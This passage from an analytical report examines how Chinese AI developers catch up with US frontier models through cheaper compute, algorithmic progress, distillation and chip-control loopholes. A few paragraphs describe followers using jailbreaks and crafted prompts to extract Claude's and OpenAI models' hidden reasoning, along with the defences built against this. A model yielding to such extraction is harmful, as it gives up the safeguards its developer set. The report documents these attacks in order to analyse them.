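| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | About 3× |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Algorithms in general | 2× to 6× |
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | Frontier models | About 6× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | About 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |
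| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | All training, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Pre-training of small models with public methods and data, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57× |

The LessWrong post estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, which is the question that matters most for followers. This can happen faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower knows the goal is achievable and may be able to learn from the leader's model. But the post's top figure is uncertain. The rates for individual levels of capability run from about 2× to 30,000× a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which tried a similar method, called it "quite unreliable". A critical commenter added that newer models are trained harder towards benchmarks and often use more compute at inference, which moves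 part of the compute out of training. The post's forecast for the following year was a more cautious 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. A central estimate of around 10× a year seems reasonable, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

Even software progress of 10× a year does not fully explain how little compute DeepSeek seems to have used to train R1. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) speculatively estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1. At 10× a year, software progress would have cut the compute needed only 2.3-fold in the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1, leaving a factor of about four unexplained. DeepSeek may have been unusually efficient or learned a good deal from OpenAI's work, or the o1 estimate may be too high.

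### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million paid for

The most famous number in this debate is the $5.58 million training cost in DeepSeek's technical report on V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the run's roughly 2.79 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, so 2,000 chips would need about 58 days to complete the run.

The figure leaves out failed runs, earlier experiments, salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the reasoning training that turned V3 into R1. These omissions are large. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, including its share of servers and networking, 2,000 chips would cost $60 million. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had a few tens of thousands of chips. Over a year, 20,000 chips running continuously supply 175 million GPU-hours, and the V3 run would have used less than 2% of that.

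Much of the rest probably went to experiments. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs, even though both can study what the leaders have published. American companies follow the same pattern. It is therefore fair to compare V3's $5.6 million with the cost of another model's final run, but misleading to compare it with OpenAI's annual budget.

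In September 2026, US security agencies raised a different objection. They accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of training on American models' outputs, and said this had let DeepSeek understate V3's cost (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. If they are true, American developers paid for part of V3's capability, but DeepSeek's count of GPU-hours could still be correct.

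The $5.6 million is best read as the late-2024 price of one final run by a company that already had the staff, chips and methods. The price of matching V3 has since fallen sharply. If hardware improves by 49% a year and software by 10× a year, an equivalent run in late 2026 would cost about $25,000. If software improves by only 2× a year, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, the run would cost about $630,000. Spending either sum to match V3 would not make a developer a fast follower today, because the frontier has moved far beyond V3.

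### Diminishing returns to compute

In the three-developer example the large investor keeps 1,000 times the resources of the smallest developer, but the model does not fix how much better its models are. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the advantage eventually becomes negligible. They start from a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs:

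L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. C is effective compute, the number of operations adjusted for better algorithms. More compute cannot bring the loss below 1.7, and each tenfold increase in C cuts the part above 1.7 by only 30%.

Now take a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every model and a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both gain a factor of 1.4 a year from hardware and 2.8 from algorithms. The meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. If both start with effective compute C₀, the difference in loss after t years is

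ΔL = 1070 × C₀^(−0.155) × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)).

At t = 0 the two terms in the last bracket are equal, so the gap is zero. The leader's term then shrinks faster, which opens a gap, but both terms approach zero in the long run, so the gap closes. With these numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it has fallen to 0.09, although the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much.

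The peak could come much later, at about ten years, under an older scaling law with a smaller exponent. The paper's data are also mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best had moved close to the overall leader on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But when Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. They also doubt that the argument applies to reinforcement learning, in which models can learn skills beyond predicting human text. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from that kind of training.

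A more basic problem is that loss has a floor, so models that keep improving must end up with similar losses. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include all three from the earlier paper, proves that this happens on any measure with an upper limit. On a measure without one, the gap between models vanishes only if scores grow more slowly than log log C, an extremely slow rate.

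Two models can converge on one measure while diverging on another. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a model fails if it gets any step wrong. A follower with a 1% error rate per step can complete a 69-step task half the time, while a leader with a 0.5% error rate can complete 138 steps half the time. If both error rates then fall tenfold, the difference between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05 percentage points, but the follower can now complete about 693 steps and the leader 1,386. A user who needs short answers checked by a person will hardly notice the leader's advantage, but it will have grown for a user who wants a model to work alone for days.

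The evidence from 2026 does not so far show general convergence. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open-weight models had fallen slightly further behind since October 2025. This is only a weak test of the argument, since companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek are not developers with small, fixed budgets. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that Chinese companies have stayed a steady distance behind the frontier because the compute gap has been roughly steady too.

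### Where performance has a ceiling

Followers catch up completely on tasks that a model can do almost perfectly. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now adds almost no accuracy. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where engines can still improve against one another but a cheap smartphone already beats any human player.

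Some office work may be heading the same way. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of the AI measurement company Larridin, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handled "reasonably well" about 75% of the engineering tasks his company tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models were still better at the most complex tasks. This is one company's assessment of its own customers' work, but it fits the pattern a ceiling would produce.

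General capability shows no sign of reaching a ceiling. According to Epoch AI, the frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A follower can therefore match the leader on more and more tasks while remaining months behind overall. In competitive fields such as trading, even a small remaining advantage can be worth a lot.

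### Gains that appear only at large scale

The three-developer example also assumes that a better algorithm helps all budgets equally, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that it does not. The researchers removed recent innovations one at a time from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, all the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, while the older estimate for 2012 to 2023 was a factor of 22,000.

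To find the missing gains, they compared the LSTM and the transformer at increasing scale. The LSTM is an older network design that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer, which almost every large language model now uses, relates all the pieces of a passage to one another. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023, the results imply a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. For a very small run of 10^16 operations, the total gain may be only 20-fold, less than hardware improved over a similar period.

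If this is right, the access effect is weaker for small developers than the usual averages suggest, and the performance effect is stronger for leaders. The size of the difference is uncertain because the result depends on an extrapolation that, as Epoch AI points out, spans about five orders of magnitude of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for changes of this kind in historical data and found them negligible.

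*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but questions its cause. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their employers kept buying more compute. Developers with less compute might then look for other kinds of improvement, and Chinese companies may be doing so. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst at the Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that these companies had cut the calculations in a transformer's most compute-intensive step roughly tenfold because they could not afford the usual method.

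*Pretraining progress is mostly data* has more encouraging results for small developers. It paired published training methods with public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained a small model on each combination, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for the same score 12-fold, and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. Anyone can download these datasets, but the gains were measured only in runs of at most 10^19 operations. Larger models may benefit less from careful filtering, since they can absorb more low-quality text without much harm. However, many of the newer methods were designed for large runs, and the experiment was too small to show their full value.

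Frontier training runs are millions of times larger than any of these experiments. The dispute probably matters less to the main Chinese companies than to universities and hobbyists. DeepSeek already trains transformers at a scale where they have a huge advantage over older designs. Its problem is that it has less compute than the leading companies. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI concludes that greater efficiency probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage. Epoch AI expects training on the leaders' outputs to help the most, but not enough to make up the difference.

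### Frontier performance on a gaming computer

Running a model of a given quality has also become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming GPU costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 from July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 when it came out about eight months earlier.

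The real lag may be longer, since developers of small models are more likely to train them for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its research through October 2026, contains no newer estimate for gaming computers. Their lag cannot be shorter than the lag for open-weight models of any size, which averaged four months in early 2026. The lag for gaming computers may have grown if the best open-weight models no longer fit on a single graphics card.

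The owner of such a computer can run the model but could not have afforded to train it. Companies with far more compute trained these models, and many of them made a small model perform well by training it much longer than usual or on a larger model's outputs.

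## How capability passes from leader to follower

Cheaper chips and better algorithms help every developer, but a follower also has to learn how to build what the leader has built. It can do this by watching what the leader releases, reading papers, downloading weights, hiring the leader's staff, training on the outputs of the leader's models, or stealing. Some of these methods save the follower far more work than others.

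### Ideas and people

Sometimes a follower learns only that something is possible. Before o1-preview, a company with little compute would have taken a large risk by using most of it on reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's announcement of the model removed much of that risk. Epoch AI compares the effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first. Epoch's best example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

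A follower that knows which capability to aim for still needs a method, data and compute. Even if it understood a new method on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders can delay followers from learning that a capability exists by keeping the model secret, but only until they start selling the capability.

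Followers can also learn the method from published research, but papers rarely cover every detail, so followers run many experiments to find out what works. Leaders can slow them down by publishing less. Papers also do little to make up for a follower's shortage of compute, because leaders read them too. DeepSeek has published a memory-saving version of attention and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute, and any American company can use both on far more chips.

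Employees who change jobs take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Their new employer still has to provide the chips and the data. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, for example, but many others move from poorer organisations to richer ones, partly for higher pay. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. Hiring from the leaders is therefore probably a minor channel for Chinese followers.

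### Copying the model itself

Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets its full capability at once, but needs hardware to run it. Lambert and Brand said in the podcast *Open models recap* that just loading Kimi K3 takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips. The weights also don't include the training data or the know-how needed to build a better model. Because the top American models are closed, downloading weights mostly passes capability from one follower to another. Developers can slow this with restrictive licences, but only among people who respect them. Tencent, for example, barred use in the European Union, Britain and South Korea.

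Stealing the weights of a closed model would give the thief the same benefits. Stolen trade secrets are worth less because the thief still has to train a model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a 2024 case in which the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for allegedly stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Good security is the main obstacle to theft. Successful thefts may go unnoticed, so known cases are a poor guide to how often theft happens.

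### Three ways to learn from a stronger model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or judgments of a stronger one, the teacher. It requires only access to the teacher, not a break-in. Leading companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In the simplest method, engineers send the teacher model many questions, discard the poor answers and train the student model to imitate the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a typical project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer said the method is appealing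 because the developer pays for a difficult answer once and can reuse it many times.

A student model can learn more from the teacher's reasoning than from its answers alone. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, from which the student learns little about how to solve the next one. The reasoning includes the intermediate steps, with their mistakes and corrections. R1's reasoning was visible, and DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several sizes of Qwen2.5. The next table shows the percentage scores that Epoch AI collected for these trained models.

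| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 kept almost all of R1's skill on the easier mathematics test but lost much of it on the two harder tests. This distillation takes about 4 billion tokens of text, a tiny fraction of the amount used in pre-training.

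A teacher can also grade the student's attempts at a task, with its scores serving as the reward in reinforcement learning. This is most useful for tasks with no automatic check, such as writing a clear report. The blogger Ben Thompson has argued that this kind of grading makes distillation more important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert disagrees, saying that a large run involves perhaps 20 to 40 million attempts and that sending them all to a rival's best model would be slow and extremely expensive. But a follower could buy a much smaller number of scores and use them to train its own grader.

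### What hidden reasoning protects

OpenAI has hidden the raw reasoning of its models since o1-preview. This makes it harder for followers to train on that reasoning, but they can still train on the answers, which OpenAI can't hide because customers pay for them. When a model works as an agent, customers usually also see which tools it uses, since their own software has to run them. A follower can also use the leader's model as a grader, which only has to return a score. To prevent these other uses, a leader has to identify the follower and cut it off, or make its product worse.

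Followers have also found partial ways around the restriction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from DeepSeek that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result may not match Claude's original reasoning, but it may still be good training material. According to Lambert and Brand, Chinese developers also use jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to bypass its restrictions) to obtain the original reasoning.

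### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Anthropic traced the traffic through IP addresses and request metadata, in some cases to individual researchers. It caught MiniMax while the company was still training its model. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic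 to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of "systematic" distillation of U.S. AI models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the advisory's central claim, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The table below combines Anthropic's February figures with the advisory's allegations, as reported by CyberScoop and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

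| Company | Exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's February count | What the September advisory alleges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of 18 US models, with millions of exchanges since mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Extraction of reasoning and of data for reinforcement learning |
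| Alibaba | Not named | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| StepFun | Not named | Extraction of reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Not named | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

DeepSeek, the most famous of these companies, accounts for 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of Anthropic's February total. They included grading, but were too few to cover even one large reinforcement learning run of the size Lambert describes. MiniMax collected far more. Epoch AI estimates that its exchanges may have come to 100 billion tokens, 25 times the number needed to distil R1.

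Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that in September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, nearly seven times the February figure, and that OpenAI said users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models.

Release dates limit how much some of the allegations can explain. The advisory lists Fable 5 among the models Moonshot used for K2 and K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July, so Fable 5 could have influenced only the last few weeks of K3's training. The list for DeepSeek includes Grok 4, which came out about six months after DeepSeek's R1 and so cannot have contributed to it.

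Large-scale distillation very probably took place, but how much it improved the Chinese models is much harder to establish. These accusations are specific, and OpenAI and three government agencies have made similar ones. The documents that Reuters reviewed show Chinese researchers openly describing how they train on American models' outputs. However, outsiders cannot check the account records behind the accusations, and Anthropic both competes with the accused companies and supports chip controls.

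### Replies and sanctions

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had dismissed similar accusations from the White House in April as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. China's foreign ministry credited the country's progress to "high-level scientific and technological self-reliance", Osmonbekov wrote.

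Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, they told American counterparts at talks in Chengdu in July that distillation was a standard technique, but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. They made no firm commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems. CyberScoop notes that leading AI companies themselves face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who accuse them of training on copyrighted work without permission.

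Washington has been slow to impose sanctions over distillation. The obvious tool is the Commerce Department's Entity List, since exporters need a US licence to supply controlled technology to a listed company. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that the White House had considered listing DeepSeek for allegedly helping China's military and intelligence services, but decided against it to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. The government had still not listed any Chinese model developer over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November it listed a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, but for suspected chip diversion, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*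 (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

### Countermeasures

American companies have done more to stop distillation than their government has. A single request for data analysis looks innocent, so Anthropic has built software to detect suspicious patterns, such as tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It shares technical clues with other AI companies and cloud providers. It also checks applicants more carefully for educational, research and start-up accounts, which resellers had often exploited.

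Zhou reported that in October Anthropic added a feature called "preserved thinking", which stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation. Editing had been one way to get the model to reveal its reasoning. Anthropic also separated its models from one another more strictly.

The September advisory suggested a more aggressive defence, in which providers subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them. Bad training data might harm a follower more than losing an account, which it can replace. But as The Next Web warned, an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

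Defences against distillation seem to be having some effect. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of stronger safeguards, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A source familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had slowed its work too, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If so, one company's defences may send followers to another company whose models are nearly as good. These accounts come from anonymous sources, but they are some of the best evidence that distillation was helping, since blocking it would otherwise cause no delay.

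### Gaps that open with each new method

Followers also caught up before anyone accused them of distillation on this scale. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a repeating cycle. A leader develops a new method and jumps ahead. Other companies work out the method, copy it and close the gap, until another new method opens the gap again.

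The analysis divides the history of language models into three eras, each with different benchmarks. Within each era, it sets the best result at 100 and averages the scores. It then measures how long open-weight models took to match the era's first leading closed model.

| Era | Leading closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
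| Reasoning | o1-preview | Updated R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic, other baseline | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

The first figure counts from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 8.5 months for reasoning is about twice the 4.3 months between the releases of o1-preview and the original R1. R1 matched o1-preview on several individual tests but was 12.1 points behind on this average.

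Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time needed to catch up halves in each era. This result is based on only three eras and depends on which model is the baseline. If the baseline is GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own agentic tests, the time falls by only about 30% between the second and third eras. *How far behind are open models?* found that the overall gap had grown since R1. Both findings can be true, because followers may match the first model of an era quickly while the leaders have already released several better ones.

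The cycle is more convincing than the halving. It explains why a gap measured shortly after a breakthrough can be very different from one measured a year later. It also suggests that blocking distillation alone would not end fast following. Llama 3.1 came from Meta, an American company with plenty of chips, and DeepSeek's R1 paper describes a reinforcement learning method that others could copy without access to OpenAI's models.

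### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic makes a slightly weaker claim, that the rapid progress of Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Two people familiar with how Chinese developers work disagreed with the official, describing distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

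Nobody has published a good measurement of how much distillation contributes to followers' capabilities. A proper test would train the same model twice, once with examples from the latest Claude and once with examples from an older open-weight model, with everything else kept the same. Florian Brand doubts that any company will publish such a test, because the company would have to reveal how it obtained the examples.

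The indirect evidence is patchy. Epoch AI compared the distilled Qwen models with others and found that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed severalfold on GPQA Diamond but by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH, so results on a single benchmark can be very misleading. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly through distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation may explain only part of that gain. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a follower several times more efficient across a broad range of tasks.

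A rough calculation turns this guess into months. If software improves tenfold a year and the largest training runs grow fivefold, the frontier's effective compute grows 50-fold a year. The time that a given saving is worth is then

months = 12 × ln(saving) / ln(50).

A threefold saving is worth 3.4 months and a sixfold saving 5.5 months. Without distillation, a follower now five months behind would be roughly eight to eleven months behind. If software improves only twofold a year, the same savings are worth 5.7 and 9.3 months. The calculation assumes that performance depends only on effective compute, a considerable simplification, but it shows that distillation could be a large part of the explanation without being all of it.

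Lambert and Brand think imitation matters less than that. They estimate that followers gain a few months in fields where a leader is unusually strong. They argue that imitation mainly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which now produces most of the difficult skills and which followers must do themselves. They also argue that stronger teacher models do not reliably produce better students. A leading public dataset of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small Alibaba model, and researchers who tried newer teachers have struggled to improve on it.

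Their best argument is that few companies have matched the GLM or Kimi models, even though anyone can download them and train on their outputs. Distillation therefore can't be sufficient for catching up. It could still be necessary, since a skilled company might fall well behind without it.

Chinese developers have other strengths. Lambert and Brand, who visited several of them in April 2026, describe teams of 200 or 300 researchers, mostly in their mid-twenties, concentrating on a single model. These companies also serve far fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, which leaves more of their chips free for training. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, argues that distillation alone is unlikely to have brought K3 so close to the best American models, and points to the talent and resources China is devoting to AI.

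Distillation has probably shortened the gap by several months for companies that were already good at training large models. It cannot easily take them past the leaders, because it teaches skills that the leaders' models already have. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

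The new safeguards could provide a better test, since Chinese progress should slow noticeably in 2027 if distillation was essential. But on 19 November the United States also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot trains its models on rented chips abroad, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any delay to its models. Z.ai may be a slightly clearer case because it has begun operating its own data centre with Chinese chips, although the new restrictions could also delay GLM-5.5.

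## What chip export controls restrict and how much computing power gets through

US export controls restrict finished AI chips, the high-bandwidth memory inside them, chipmaking equipment, and remote access to chips through cloud services. The latest addition is the November restriction on overseas data centres. Chinese developers still get a good deal of computing power, some of it legally.

### From chipmaking equipment to cloud services

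The controls most directly target finished chips. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to send advanced AI chips to China. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Without this rule, they would miss most of Nvidia's chips, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor and feeds it data. A language model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. R1 has 37 billion active parameters. At one byte each, a chip whose memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second can read them about 108 times a second, however fast its processor is. Serving many users together lets each read produce more tokens, but memory still often limits speed. The United States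 restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identifies HBM as the bottleneck in producing Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and Epoch AI expects Chinese memory makers to ease that bottleneck only gradually through 2030.

Controls on chipmaking equipment limit which chips China can make. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the value added in this industry, so a few allied governments can block most of the supply. The most important restricted machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, makes 7-nanometre chips with older machines by printing in several passes. *From Chips to LLMs* (Kumar and Sahu, 2026) puts the yield of SMIC's finer 5-nanometre process at about 20%, so about four in five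 chips are faulty.

Until last month, the controls did not cover cloud services. BIS had decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent restricted chips located in Malaysia.

A limit on new chips usually takes a year or more to affect models, because developers keep the chips they already have. Suppose a developer doubles its stock of chips every year until a ban stops all purchases. After six months it still has 71% of the chips it would otherwise have had, and after a year it has half. Chips sold just before the ban also take time to install (Epoch AI assumes about four months), and training and testing a model then takes several more months. For example, the United States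 barred sales of Nvidia's H800 to China in late 2023, but more than a year later DeepSeek released V3 and R1, which it had trained on H800s from before the ban.

### Changes of course since 2022

The October 2022 rules required licences to export advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to anywhere in China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 that stayed within the limits by having slower links between chips. In October 2023 BIS kept the licensing requirement and adjusted the limits to close such loopholes from 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs far fewer operations per second but has fast memory.

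In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the weights of some models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw it until November 2026.

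In April 2025, the government began requiring a licence to export the H20, which stopped sales. It agreed to grant licences in July, and in December it also approved sales of the H200, which performs more than six times as many operations per second as the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that decision into a rule on 15 January. BIS now considers applications for the H200 and weaker chips case by case. An exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders. Its total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its US shipments. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

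Beijing then discouraged the purchases that Washington had just allowed. The Chinese government ordered a block on H200 imports in January 2026 and told companies not to buy the chip unless necessary, according to Kumar and Sahu. On 22 April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China. On the American side, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. During those months Chinese policy did more than American policy to keep H200s out of China.

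### The rules in force in December 2026

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, the same as the H200's. The table shows the main rules for chips.

| Destination or use | Rule |
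|---|---|
| Exports from the US to users in China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Licence required, decided case by case |
| More powerful chips for China | Licence required, normally refused |
| Chips for Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries | Licence required, normally refused |
| Chips for data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-headquartered companies | Licence required since 19 November 2026 |
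| Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand | Licence required since 19 November 2026, with an exclusion for qualifying US companies |

In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters that Chinese companies' foreign branches need licences too, but renting chips remained legal. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that after Moonshot released Kimi K3, BIS began mapping how Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips abroad. BIS then issued its November rule, which it said was meant to prevent companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipments (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

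According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and operate as one. It also applies if the owner of chips already abroad starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers without US approval to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

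The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. That many chips, running at 40% of peak speed, would take more than ten years to finish a frontier-scale training run of 10^26 FLOP, but they would be enough for small experiments or for serving a modest number of users. A Chinese company could perhaps rent from several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each, but it could not easily combine them for one large run.

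One large gap remains because Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The article also cites reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and that banks have frozen loans for related projects. The rule may therefore have reduced supply well before its February deadline.

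### Bills before Congress

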